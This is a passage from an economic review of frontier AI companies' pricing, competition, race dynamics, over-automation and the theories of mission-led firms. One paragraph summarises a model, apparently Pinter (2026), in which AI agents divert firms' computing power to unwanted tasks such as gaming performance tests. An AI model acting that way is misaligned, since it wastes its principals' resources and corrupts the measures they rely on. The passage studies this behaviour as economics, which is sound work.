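| Profit, households and stable jobs, for the lowest-paid jobs | 33% | 67% | 20% |
| Profit, households and stable jobs, for the highest-paid jobs | 15% | 58% | 20% |

A firm that cares about stable jobs charges more than the profit maximiser at first. The price of its AI is also the wage of the people who compete with it, so it can protect their pay only by keeping the price up. On these numbers, it initially sells about a fifth less AI than the profit maximiser, while the firm that values gains to households sells about two-thirds more. Valuing something besides profit can therefore slow automation or speed it up, depending on what the firm values.

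This makes it hard to infer a firm's aims from its prices. In the lowest-paid jobs, a firm with all three aims starts with a markup of 33% and one that cares only about profit starts at 32%, so an outsider could not tell them apart for years.

Raising the price also protects workers very little, saving an average worker about 3% of the old wage in the table. The protection almost disappears when AI is cheaper, because *n*/*q* shrinks as AI does more of the work. If AI could do the job at a fifth of the cost of labour instead of half, its starting price under the formulas would be about 30% of the old wage whether or not the firm cared about stable jobs. A company that tried to protect jobs through its prices would therefore achieve less as full automation got closer.

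Concern for the poor makes even less difference. Lehr and Restrepo take *g* from the priorities implied by the American tax system and find that this raises markups in the lowest-paid jobs by only 0.1 percentage points. The effect is small partly because not all low-paid workers live in poor households. The average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no wages to lose. Making the firm ten times as concerned about inequality adds only about one percentage point to those markups.

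A government that controlled the supply of AI and cared equally about welfare and stable jobs would charge much less than a company with the same concerns. Its markup would start at 7% in the lowest-paid jobs and under 1% in the highest-paid, then fall to zero over time. The company's markup would stay at 20% because it would still want profit for its owners. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that an AI monopolist can help society most by not exploiting its market power, except perhaps in the first few years.

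### Who gains when a monopolist slows down

A monopolist that cares only about profit can also slow automation. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, study an economy in which some workers have skills that AI can replace and others have skills that companies need to build AI. A single seller restricts its output to keep the price of AI high. It also hires fewer AI builders, which holds down their wages.

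The simplest version of their model has two equal groups of workers, each earning 100 before AI arrives. The table shows what happens when AI becomes four times as productive as it was when firms first found it worth using.

| | Before AI | Competing sellers | One seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers whom AI can replace | 100 | 50 | 69 |
| Workers who can build AI | 100 | 200 | 144 |
| Profit of the AI seller | 0 | 0 | 24 |
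| Total output | 200 | 250 | 237 |

The replaceable workers are better off with a monopoly if the government does nothing. But a government could make both groups better off under competition. It could tax the builders 50 to restore the replaceable workers to 100, and the builders would still have 150. With a monopolist, restoring those workers to 100 would take a tax of only 31, but the builders would be left with 113 because they earned less to begin with.

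Taxing the monopolist's profit would not be enough on its own, since the profit is 24 and the losses are 31. In this example, profit covers the losses only once AI is about six times as productive as at the start. Jackson and Kanik show that the early shortfall is unavoidable, because wages start to fall as soon as firms adopt AI while profit builds up slowly. Displaced workers who are promised a share of AI profits may therefore receive little in the years when they first need the money.

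Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, doubt that a high price protects displaced workers. In their main model, a foreign monopolist sells AI to a country's firms, and each firm either automates fully or not at all. A slightly higher price brings no jobs back. It makes goods more expensive, reduces the variety on sale and sends more money abroad. Displaced workers may earn more in money terms, but their wages usually buy less. They can be hurt first by losing their jobs to AI and again when the seller raises its price.

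The disagreement is about how easily employers can switch back. Lehr and Restrepo assume that employers can swap workers for AI, or AI for workers, at any time, so the price of AI sets the worker's wage. That may describe a translation agency that uses both. A bank that has closed its call centre and rebuilt its systems around AI is closer to Athey and Scott Morton's case. An AI seller that wants to protect workers through its prices probably has to do so before its customers reorganise around AI.

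Athey and Scott Morton also let the monopolist charge a fixed access fee on top of a price per use. They find that when one is capped, the monopolist raises the other. A low advertised price per use is therefore weak evidence that a company is giving up profit, unless its other charges are low too.

### Danger, and workers with nowhere to go

Lehr and Restrepo exclude catastrophic risk and say their conclusions apply only to AI that poses no existential danger. Their analysis is therefore of limited use for understanding frontier AI companies, which mostly cite danger rather than wages as their reason for caution.

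Some kinds of harm are easy to add to the calculation. Suppose each unit of AI that costs $1 to supply also does *h* dollars of expected harm to outsiders, and the firm gives this harm the same weight of 0.5 that it gives to households' other gains and losses. Its long-run price would then be $1.20 + $0.60*h*. If *h* is more than 50 cents, the firm should charge more than the $1.50 that a pure profit maximiser would charge if it never had to pay for the harm. Lehr and Restrepo's advice to price close to cost would then be wrong even in the long run.

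Raising the price is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe, though. One customer determined to build a weapon would be enough to cause one, and he would probably pay $1.50 as readily as $1.20. The firm's main decision would be whether to release the model at all, and the modified Lerner rule doesn't help with that.

The model also assumes that there is always some work AI can't do, and that displaced workers move into it at 4% a year. This is why the concern for stable jobs fades in the long run. Full automation would leave very little work for them to move into. If nobody could move, the starting markups in the table would never change, and a firm that valued stable jobs would charge more than the profit maximiser indefinitely. Lehr and Restrepo's numbers are for the automation of one occupation at a time, and are least reliable for full automation, which some of these companies are aiming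 at.

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, discloses on the title page that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Anyone can check the algebra, and the main conclusion would cost Anthropic money if it had the market power the paper assumes. The company would be happier with another conclusion, that taxing AI to protect workers is a mistake when a few firms with market power control it. The connection matters most for the choices that algebra can't settle, such as leaving out catastrophic risk and asking how a firm with a social mandate should behave instead of whether any firm has one. Lehr and Restrepo are open about the second choice, writing that they don't know what is in the minds of AI companies' chief executives.

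### More than one seller

No company has a monopoly on AI. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. During 2025 the largest model maker usually had between 25% and 50% of usage, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point. OpenRouter is only a small part of the market, so these shares are a rough guide. Sellers still seem to have some power over prices. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet they had only about a quarter of usage in December 2025.

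The elasticity of 3 is also uncertain, because Lehr and Restrepo borrow it from research on ordinary goods. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a company hosting an open-source model cuts its price by 1%, usage of the model on its service rises by about 1.1% in the short run. Demand for AI as a whole should respond even less, because some of that added usage comes from rival hosts. A monopolist facing an elasticity of 1.1 would charge 11 times its cost, and one facing an elasticity below 1 could always earn more by raising its price. But buyers need time to find new uses for cheaper AI, so the long-run elasticity is probably higher.

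The direction of Lehr and Restrepo's result does not depend on the exact elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, the long-run markup would be 100% for the pure profit maximiser and 33% for the firm that also values gains to households. With an elasticity of 5, the markups would be 25% and 11%.

Competition matters more than the elasticity. In one extension, Lehr and Restrepo let several identical firms choose how much AI to supply, which is Cournot competition, as in Gabszewicz and Vial's model. This divides the 1 − μ in the rule by the number of firms. With four firms and an elasticity of 3, long-run markups fall to 9% for pure profit maximisers and 4% for firms that value gains to households, a gap of 5 percentage points compared with 30 for a monopolist. The gap is smaller because competition has already pushed the price close to cost, leaving firms that value gains to households little room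 to lower it further.

Competition weakens the concern for stable jobs less than the motive to lower prices, because the jobs term is not divided by the number of firms. For a job at average pay, four pure profit maximisers would start with a markup of about 8%, and four firms that also valued stable jobs would start at about 11%. The concern for jobs added 7 points to a monopolist's markup, so it keeps almost half of its effect with four firms, while the effect of the motive to lower prices falls from 17 points to 4.

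Common ownership could undo some of this. Four firms that each cared only about their own profit would have a long-run markup of about 9%. If their owners were half-diversified, as in Azar and Vives' example, the firms would give some weight to each other's profits, and the markup would be about 24%. A socially minded firm would then have more room to cut its price.

The extension assumes that all sellers have the same aims. A firm that holds back AI to protect jobs would have much less effect if its rivals cared only about profit, because they could sell to the customers it turned away.

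## Theory: whether competition leaves room for any aim but profit

A company that delays a model or cuts its price for the public's sake gives up money that a rival may take. If such companies always lost their customers or their funding, only profit maximisers would remain, and what founders wanted or charters required would hardly matter. Economists call this the market selection argument, and it is a common reason for treating AI companies as profit maximisers whatever their stated purpose.

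### The selection argument

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian compared markets to natural selection. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and they look far-sighted although they were just lucky. In the same way, firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended.

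Friedman argued in 1953 that firms prosper and expand when their behaviour happens to match profit maximisation, and otherwise shrink unless outsiders keep putting money in. He concluded that economists could assume firms maximise profit without asking what managers want.

Frontier AI companies depend on outside money, so the AI version of the argument is about investors. Anthropic's current revenue could not pay for all the computing power it has committed to buy, so the rest has to come from investors who expect a return. If they think a company will give up profit for its mission, they will back a rival instead. The company will then buy fewer chips, train weaker models and fall behind. On this view, even a company whose staff care only about safety must behave like a profit maximiser, or it will lose its influence over the technology.

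In Alchian's own, weaker version of the argument, a firm survives by making *some* profit and only needs to do better than its actual rivals. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if nobody is trying hard. If every frontier company spent 5% of its budget on safety research that brought in no money, none of them would fall behind the others. A rival that spent nothing on such research could pull ahead, so the argument depends on whether such a rival exists and can get funding.

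In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) set out when investors would enforce profit maximisation. If people can trade every risk and investors' forecasts are correct, no investor will fund a firm that gives up profit, so the market eliminates such firms immediately. Neither condition fits frontier AI well, because no asset pays out only if full automation arrives, and investors disagree widely about whether it will. Overly optimistic investors can keep a company in business for years.

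Selection may also fail to bring the economy to a steady state, where only profit maximisers could persist. Blume and Easley found this in earlier work on firms that grow by reinvesting their earnings. As money moves between firms, prices change, and so does the ranking of firms by profitability. Inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones.

### Profit maximisers that go bankrupt

A firm can also fail because it maximises profit. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, study a company with uncertain earnings that goes bankrupt when its cash reserve runs out. Its profit is the present value of what it pays to investors. Keeping a dollar in reserve delays its payment, which lowers its present value, but also makes bankruptcy less likely. This benefit shrinks as the reserve grows, so a profit maximiser builds the reserve up to a certain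 level and pays out everything above it. Because the reserve never exceeds that level, a long enough run of losses can wipe it out. Dutta and Radner prove that this is certain to happen, although it may take a long time.

Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 billion, and its investors discount the future at 10% a year. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, a profit maximiser would stop saving once it had $5.7 billion. Starting from a full reserve, it would last 28 years on average.

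Now suppose a similar company pays its investors 80% of what the profit maximiser would pay on each date and keeps the other 20%. When losses bankrupt the profit maximiser, this company still has its extra savings. If it then pays out half of its average earnings, it has about a 62% chance of never going bankrupt. At the start, the profit maximiser's payouts are worth $10 billion to investors and this company's are worth at least $8 billion. Investors would still fund it if the same money could earn them no more than $8 billion elsewhere. If some new companies behave like this in every generation, they accumulate while the profit maximisers go bankrupt, until almost none of the surviving firms are profit maximisers.

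A company can pursue an aim other than profit only if its business is better than the worst one that investors are willing to fund. Dutta and Radner show that a company that can only just raise money has to maximise profit to get it. Competition would also eliminate firms that don't maximise profit, as Friedman expected, if anyone could instantly copy the best technology, because investors would then never accept less than the maximum. In frontier AI, copying seems to be fast but incomplete, since much cheaper open models have not displaced the closed ones on OpenRouter.

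Dutta and Radner's model gives only limited support to mission-led companies, because its surviving firms succeed by hoarding cash, which a company could do without caring about the public. A company that spends more than it earns has no surplus to hoard, and 28 years is a long time in an industry where the lead can change within a year. Shareholders might also replace a manager who saves too much, though Dutta and Radner think the cost of a takeover would often leave the manager some freedom. A founder with most of the votes has more freedom. The model does show that investors can knowingly fund a company that pays them less than it could.

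### When another aim brings in more profit

Having an aim besides profit can even raise a company's profit, because it changes what rivals do. Suppose two companies sell the same AI service, and each decides how much computing capacity to build. A unit of the service costs $10 to supply, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units supplied. If both maximise profit, each supplies 30 units, the price is $40 and each earns $900.

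The owners of one company now pay its manager as if every unit sold were worth an extra $22.50, and the rival finds out. The manager supplies 45 units. Because producing more would only push the price down further, the rival cuts back to 22.5 units. The price falls to $32.50, and the first company earns $1,012.50 while its rival earns $506.25. John Vickers described this effect, known as strategic delegation, in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out the contracts that owners would choose.

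The rival's owners have the same incentive. If both managers get a bonus, the best bonus for each owner is $18 a unit. Each company then supplies 36 units and earns $648, which is less than the $900 they would earn without bonuses. But an owner who dropped the bonus while the rival kept it would earn only $576. Owners who want only profit therefore end up employing managers who have other aims.

This works only if the rival believes that the manager will not change course. Once the rival has cut back to 22.5 units, the first company could earn $1,139 by reducing its own output to 33.75, so its owners would be tempted to order that cut. A charter or a mission guardian that protects managers from owners could make the original aim more believable.

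The same effect can raise the profit of a company that cares about its customers. Suppose one of the two counts each dollar that buyers gain from lower prices as worth 50 cents of its own profit, like Lehr and Restrepo's firm that values gains to households. It supplies 54 units, and its rival cuts back to 18. The company that values buyers' gains earns $972, more than the $900 it would earn if it cared only about profit. If both companies had this aim, each would supply 45 units, the price would fall to $10 and neither would earn anything, so the aim is most profitable when few rivals share it.

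The effect is reversed for a company that wants to hold back. If it treats every unit as doing $18 of harm to the public, it cuts its supply from 30 units to 18, and its rival expands from 30 to 36. The rival then earns $1,296 and the cautious company $648. Total output falls only from 60 units to 54, because the rival replaces half of what the cautious company withdraws. Competition on quantity therefore favours the mission of spreading AI widely over the mission of slowing it down.

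Competition on price can favour restraint. Fershtman and Judd find that owners who compete this way want managers who are less aggressive than a profit maximiser, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, finds that the result is closer to collusion. Suppose two companies sell slightly different services, and each one's sales are 100 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. With a unit cost of $10, two profit maximisers both charge $40 and earn $1,800. If one is known to prefer a higher price and charges $42, the other raises its price to $40.50. The first company then earns $1,808 and the second $1,860.50. A company that wanted to protect jobs by keeping AI expensive would lose nothing here, as long as it did not raise its price much further.

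AI companies seem to compete on both quantity and price. They commit to computing capacity years ahead, but they also publish prices and change them often. It is therefore hard to say which kinds of mission their market rewards.

A firm may also survive by doing more damage to its rivals than to itself. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls this spiteful behaviour. In the first example, if one company supplies 45 units and its rival stays at 30, the price drops to $25. The spiteful company earns $675 instead of $900, but its rival earns only $450. If investors mostly fund whichever company is ahead, the spiteful one wins even though it gave up profit. An AI company that sold below the most profitable price to win market share might be doing this, or it might be investing in future profit.

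Owners may also get managers with aims they did not choose. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies firms that hand computing power to AI agents, which divert some of it to a task the firms' owners don't want, such as gaming a performance test. When agents divert more, firms need fewer workers and wages fall, so the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. Agents that put some value on their firm's profit therefore divert less than they otherwise would, but they don't stop. This effect is weaker if diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, because useful work is then worth less to the agent.

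### Races

The selection argument is about companies that lose money or funding. A race for a powerful technology can change a company's behaviour even if it has plenty of money and funding and does not care about profit.

The best-known model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each decides how much safety to give up for speed, and a disaster caused by the winner hurts everyone. The crucial variable is enmity, meaning how much a team minds if another team wins. If no team minds, none has a reason to cut safety. The danger grows with enmity and can grow with the number of teams. It also grows when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind might get ahead with a small cut in safety.

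Enmity can come from fear of catastrophe as well as from greed. Suppose a company cares only about avoiding a catastrophe. If it wins the race, the risk is 2% if it took its time and 6% if it hurried. It thinks its rival is reckless and would create a 10% risk by winning. If the company takes its time, it has only a 10% chance of winning, so the overall risk is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.2%. If it hurries, it has an even chance, and the overall risk falls to 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 10% = 8%, so it should hurry.

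If the rival is an identical company with the same low opinion of the first, both hurry, and the risk is 6%, three times what it would be if both took their time. Had each known that the other's hurried model carried a 6% risk, neither would have started the race, because taking its time against a hurrying rival would have given an overall risk of 5.6%, compared with 6% if it hurried too. Their distrust caused the extra risk, without any pressure from investors.

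Competition also makes it harder to infer a company's motives from its behaviour. A company that copies a rival's shorter tests may be protecting its sales, or it may believe that the world will be safer if it wins. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the outcome as a collective action problem, in which all the companies spend less on safety than they would like and none improves its position.

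A little experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The experiment tested whether people respond to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. Falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. The participants were playing a simplified game with no board, regulator or reputation to consider, so this is evidence about a human tendency and not about any company.

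*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: companies discount the future, ignore some of the danger they create for others, and want to take the prize from their rivals. A company that counted everybody's losses as its own would be free of the second pressure, but it could still feel the third if it believed it would use the prize better than anyone else. The paper also reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) model of two firms, a perpetual race is possible when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high.

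Companies might also agree to slow down, but they would then have difficulty keeping the agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines what happens when firms can advance in secret before they release anything. The longer rivals take to notice, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build. Suppose two companies have agreed to go slowly. Either could secretly speed up and gain $20 billion a year until the other noticed. Both would then race, and each would permanently earn $4 billion a year less than under the agreement. If the interest rate is 10% and detection takes a year, the cheating company gains $20 billion and loses future income worth $40 billion. If detection takes two years, it gains about $38 billion and loses about $36 billion, so cheating pays.

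The patience of the company's owners matters as much as how quickly the rival detects cheating. If they discounted the future at 25% instead of 10%, the lost income would be worth only $16 billion, and cheating would pay even if the rival noticed within a year.

### The firms that buy automation

Competition among the customers of AI companies matters too, because those customers decide how many people lose their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competing employers will automate more than is good for their own profits. Workers are also customers, so each layoff takes some spending away from the whole industry. The firm keeps all of the savings on wages but bears only a fraction of the lost sales, and the rest falls on its rivals.

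In their model, *N* identical firms each choose what share of their jobs to automate. Let *s* be the saving on each automated job, which is the wage minus the cost of AI. Let ℓ be the spending that the industry loses when one worker loses a job. It equals the wage, times the share of pay that the worker doesn't recover through a new job or benefits, times the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. Fitting AI into the work also costs money, which rises from nothing for the easiest job to *k* for the hardest. Each firm automates until the next job would cost as much as it saves:

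share automated = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole of the lost spending:

best share for joint profit = (s − ℓ) / k

The difference between the two, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is the over-automation. It grows with the number of competitors and is zero if there is only one firm.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, AI costs 30% of the wage, and workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of their lost pay. With a wage of 100, *s* is 70 and ℓ is 100 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 35. The table applies their formulas with *k* set to 100.

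| Number of competing firms | Share of jobs automated | Compared with the best share for joint profit | Fall in workers' income | Gain in profit per original job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or all acting together | 35% | 1 times | 25% | 6.1 |
| Two | 53% | 1.5 times | 37% | 4.6 |
| Seven | 65% | 1.9 times | 46% | 1.6 |
| Very many | 70% | 2 times | 49% | 0 |

With very many competitors, automation halves workers' income and adds nothing to profit, because lost sales and the cost of integrating AI cancel out the savings on wages. Firms foresee this but automate anyway, because each firm's best choice is to automate 70% of its jobs whatever its rivals do. A firm that stopped at 35% would earn 6.1 less per job than its rivals and would still lose customers because of their layoffs.

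The case is starker when AI saves little. Suppose AI costs 70% of the wage and is easy to install, so *k* is zero. Automating a job saves the firm 30% of the wage but costs the industry 35% of the wage in sales. With two firms, the one that automates bears only half of that loss, 17.5%, so both automate everything and end up poorer. A promise to hold back would not help unless somebody could enforce it.

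The main model assumes that owners spend none of their profit on the industry's products, so every dollar that moves from wages to profit is a lost sale. In an extension, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profit in the industry. The firms then behave as if they had fewer competitors. If owners spend half their profit this way, two firms automate 47% of jobs instead of 53%, and seven automate 61% instead of 65%. The share that maximises the firms' joint profit is still 35%. With very many firms, the owners' spending makes almost no difference, because each firm gets only a tiny share of any recovered sales.

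If owners spend or invest the rest of the profit in other industries, those industries gain some of the sales that the first one loses. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think the problem would be worse in a model with many industries, since layoffs in each would reduce spending in all of them. That seems right for lost wages, but it leaves out spending from the extra profit. Their results are therefore more convincing for industries that sell to ordinary workers than for the economy as a whole.

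The result also depends heavily on the share of pay that workers recover. If it were above 100%, because displaced workers moved into better jobs, layoffs would bring customers to rival firms and competitors would automate too little. Under full automation, the share would probably be close to zero unless governments replaced the lost wages. With nothing recovered, ℓ in the example rises to 50, and firms in a market with many competitors would automate 3.5 times as much as is best for their joint profit. The model predicts that profits fall alongside mass layoffs. There is no sign of this so far, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that too few jobs have disappeared yet to test it.

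Common ownership could reduce the problem. If the owners of four competing firms were half-diversified, as in Azar and Vives' example, each firm would give some weight to the others' profits. In the layoff model, the firms would then automate 50% of jobs instead of 61%. In Azar and Vives' model, however, common ownership holds down wages.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that rival firms lose because of it, ℓ(1 − 1/N). With very many firms the tax is 35, and it would cut automation from 70% to 35%. A seller of AI could have the same effect by raising its price from 30 to 65, but it would keep the money. An AI company that charged a high price out of greed might therefore limit the harm its customers do to each other by automating, while one that priced close to cost for the public's benefit would make the over-automation worse.

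### What competition does predict

The theory supports a narrower prediction than the selection argument does. Competition puts pressure on aims other than profit in proportion to what they cost, and a company can resist as long as it earns its investors more than they could get elsewhere. In the cash-reserve example, the company could offer its investors $10 billion but they would have settled for $8 billion, which left 20% of the payouts for other purposes. A company that has promised investors nearly everything it could earn has no such margin.

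Some safety investment pays for itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a market in which businesses that build on an AI model bear the costs when it goes wrong, so they will pay more for a safer one. The provider invests in safety to collect the higher fees, and competition among those businesses generally raises the investment. Competition should preserve this kind of safety whether or not the provider cares about the public, but it does not protect people who are neither customers nor able to sue.

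A lead makes it easier for a company to keep aims that put it at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose the company that cares only about avoiding a catastrophe and thinks its rival is reckless were far enough ahead to have a 60% chance of winning if it took its time and a 90% chance if it hurried. The overall risk of catastrophe would be 5.2% if it took its time and 6.4% if it hurried, so it would now be careful, even though its beliefs were the same. A company's conduct while it is ahead is therefore a poor guide to what it will do if a rival catches up.

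Patient owners help because, as the cheating example shows, a company can keep a costly agreement only if its owners care about what they would lose later by breaking it. They help less if they expect the race to end within a few years, because rivals may then have no time left to retaliate.

Rules that bind every competitor do the most to remove competitive pressure. In the quantity example, a company that held back alone earned $648 instead of $900. If a rule made both companies hold back to the same extent, each would supply 24 units at a price of $52 and earn $1,008. Both would earn more than in the unrestrained market, and their customers would pay higher prices. So either public spirit or the pursuit of profit could lead AI companies to ask for common rules, or to make promises that apply only if their rivals do the same.

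## Theory: why founders and investors accept limits on profit

Some companies can pursue aims besides profit despite competition, but that doesn't explain why founders would commit to giving up profit before anyone forces them to, or why investors would agree. OpenAI limited what its investors could earn, and Anthropic's founders let a trust elect most of the directors. Economists have several explanations for why owners restrict themselves, and most don't assume that the owners want to serve the public.

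### Spending other people's money

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling list charitable giving among the private benefits a manager can get from a company, alongside thick carpets and a larger computer than the business needs. A founder who owns the whole company pays a full dollar for each dollar it spends on such things. After he sells 5% of the shares, each dollar costs him only 95 cents, so he spends more.

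Suppose a company would be worth $2 billion if it spent nothing on its founder's favourite cause. He values the last dollar of that spending at $1 when the total is $100 million and at 50 cents when it is $200 million. As sole owner he stops at $100 million, which leaves a company worth $1.9 billion. After selling half of it he spends $200 million, because each dollar now costs him only 50 cents, and the company is worth $1.8 billion. Buyers who foresee this pay only $900 million for their half, so the founder ends up with $1.8 billion in cash and shares and has paid for all of the extra spending himself. If his satisfaction tails off smoothly, he gets only about $69 million worth of pleasure from that extra $100 million. He would therefore pay up to $31 million to bind himself to the old budget. Jensen and Meckling call such a payment a bonding cost.

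In this theory the founder restricts his own choices to reassure investors that he will pursue profit. OpenAI's limit on returns did the opposite, so the theory is mainly useful for AI companies as a warning about missions. Anthropic's co-founders each held more than $20 billion of shares at its listing. If the company was worth $2 trillion, the highest estimate beforehand, each had about 1%, and a decision that cost shareholders $1 billion would cost a co-founder about $10 million. Somebody that rich might willingly give up $10 million to be known as the person who made AI safe, whether or not the decision made anyone safer.

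The argument assumes that outside investors care only about money and have no votes. Investors who wanted the safety work would pay more for the shares because of it, so the founder would not bear the cost alone.

Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about missions. They argue that a purpose can partly replace monitoring by shareholders, because it directs managers, motivates staff and gives outsiders something to enforce. This seems right for a purpose as specific as running a school for poor children, but Anthropic's purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit is much broader. A manager could cite it to justify releasing a model, holding it back or buying a larger computer.

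### Who decides what the contract left out

The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore started from the fact that no contract can cover every event. In their theory of property rights, owning something means having the right to decide whatever the contracts about it leave open. An AI company's contracts with investors can fix how to divide the profits, but they can't list every dangerous ability a future model might have. In such a case, the company will pursue the aim of whoever has the right to decide. Jensen and Meckling had set this matter aside, leaving the value of the right to hire and fire the manager to a future paper.

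Founders who want a board with a safety mission to decide whether a model is released must give investors a larger share of the project. Suppose a company needs $1 billion from an investor who could double the money elsewhere. The project will be worth $4 billion if the company releases its model and nothing if it doesn't. An investor with the final say will insist on release whatever the tests show, so he will accept half of the project. If the board has the final say and he expects it to withhold the model one time in four, the project's expected value is $3 billion and he will ask for two-thirds. The founders give up an extra sixth of the project to keep the board in charge. If he expected the board to withhold the model more than half the time, he would not invest even in return for the whole project.

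A founder who cared only about money would give the investor the final say, unless the board's veto also attracted customers or staff. The theory therefore predicts that mission-led AI companies will sell rights to profit more readily than they give up control. It also predicts that a stated purpose will matter little if investors hold the deciding votes.

A board's right to decide gives it less power if it will soon need more money, because an investor can refuse to provide the funding even without a vote.

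### Customers who cannot check what they buy

A patient in an emergency cannot compare hospitals or judge the treatment. In 1980 Henry Hansmann called this kind of problem contract failure and used it to explain why nonprofits exist. A nonprofit may earn profits but may not distribute them to the people who control it, so those people have less to gain from cutting corners and the nonprofit is easier to trust.

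Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, show that even a selfish founder may choose to start a nonprofit. In their model, the customer pays first, and the entrepreneur then chooses a quality that no court could verify. Poor work troubles his conscience or hurts his reputation a little. In a nonprofit, he can take the profit only as perks, such as better offices or shorter hours, which he values at less than their cost.

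Suppose quality runs up to 6, and each missing point lowers the price by $5 and causes the entrepreneur guilt equivalent to losing $2. The next point of quality costs about $2 at a level of 2 and about $4 at a level of 4. A for-profit entrepreneur stops at 2, because further improvement would cost him more than the guilt it would spare him. A nonprofit entrepreneur who values a dollar of perks at 50 cents goes on to 4, because each dollar he saves is worth only half as much to him. Customers anticipate these choices, so they pay the nonprofit $10 more.

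| What a perfect service is worth to the customer | Form | Quality | Price | Profit | Entrepreneur's gain, after perks and conscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | For-profit | 2 | $10 | $8 | $0 |
| $30 | Nonprofit | 4 | $20 | $12 | $2 |
| $100 | For-profit | 2 | $80 | $78 | $70 |
| $100 | Nonprofit | 4 | $90 | $82 | $37 |

The entrepreneur gains by giving up his right to the profit in the small market but not in the large one, where there is too much profit to spend on offices. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. They add that the promise works only if the founder can't later convert the firm to a for-profit and take what it has earned.

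A company aiming at full automation expects enormous profits, so its founders have an especially strong reason to avoid the nonprofit form or to abandon it. Contract failure also covers only part of what might go wrong. A business can't easily check what happens to its data, but it can quickly test whether a model writes good code. And the mechanism works through the price customers will pay, so it gives the company no reason to protect strangers from people who use the model to harm them.

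*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes even the basic claim. It finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and argues that it is a mistake to compare only what the two kinds of manager would gain from cheating. In the example above, if the nonprofit's manager valued the harm to his conscience or reputation at only $1 for each missing point, he would cut quality to 2, as his for-profit rival would. Hwang and Lund point out that nonprofits also own breweries and furniture makers, whose customers can judge the product well.

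### Staff who share the mission

A mission can also save a company money on wages. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models an employer who can't observe effort and so pays a bonus for success. In the model, workers who care about the result work harder even with a smaller bonus.

Suppose a research project will bring a company $6 million if it succeeds, and the chance of success depends on a researcher's effort. In a version of their model, if she cares only about money, the most profitable bonus for the company to offer is $3 million, and she works hard enough to give the project a 30% chance. If she also values success itself as much as an extra $2 million, the most profitable bonus falls to $2 million and the chance rises to 40%. The company's expected gain after paying the bonus rises from $0.9 million to $1.6 million.

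Rivals can bid up her pay. If one offers her a deal worth $1.8 million after allowing for her effort, the company has to raise the bonus to $4 million to keep her. Someone who didn't care about the mission would need a $6 million bonus, which would leave the company with nothing from the project. So a mission-led company still has to compete for staff, but it can pay them less, by the amount they think the mission is worth. If investors made it change its mission and she stopped caring, it would lose that discount. Besley and Ghatak see this danger as a reason to have trustees guard a mission, and a founder who wanted only profit could appoint trustees for the same reason.

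OpenAI's early history shows the limits of the discount. When it started as a nonprofit in 2015, it hoped its goal and structure would matter most to the best people in the field. In 2019 it said it was creating a for-profit arm partly to attract employees with "startup-like equity".

### Three readings of a good deed

*Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010) distinguishes three reasons why a company might do more for society than the law requires. Managers may be correcting their own short-sightedness, since cutting safety spending raises this year's profit but makes later lawsuits more likely. They may be acting for customers, investors or staff who are willing to pay for good behaviour, which Bénabou and Tirole call delegated philanthropy. Or they may be pursuing their own wishes at the shareholders' expense.

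Delegation makes particular sense for AI safety because only the developer can decide to test its model for two more months. People who want to help coffee growers, by contrast, could in principle send them money.

Only the last of the three motives, the managers' own wishes, conflicts with profit maximisation. Bénabou and Tirole argue that managers can follow their own wishes on a large scale only if they are hard to remove, and that doing so makes it harder for them to raise money. Founders with special voting shares are hard to remove.

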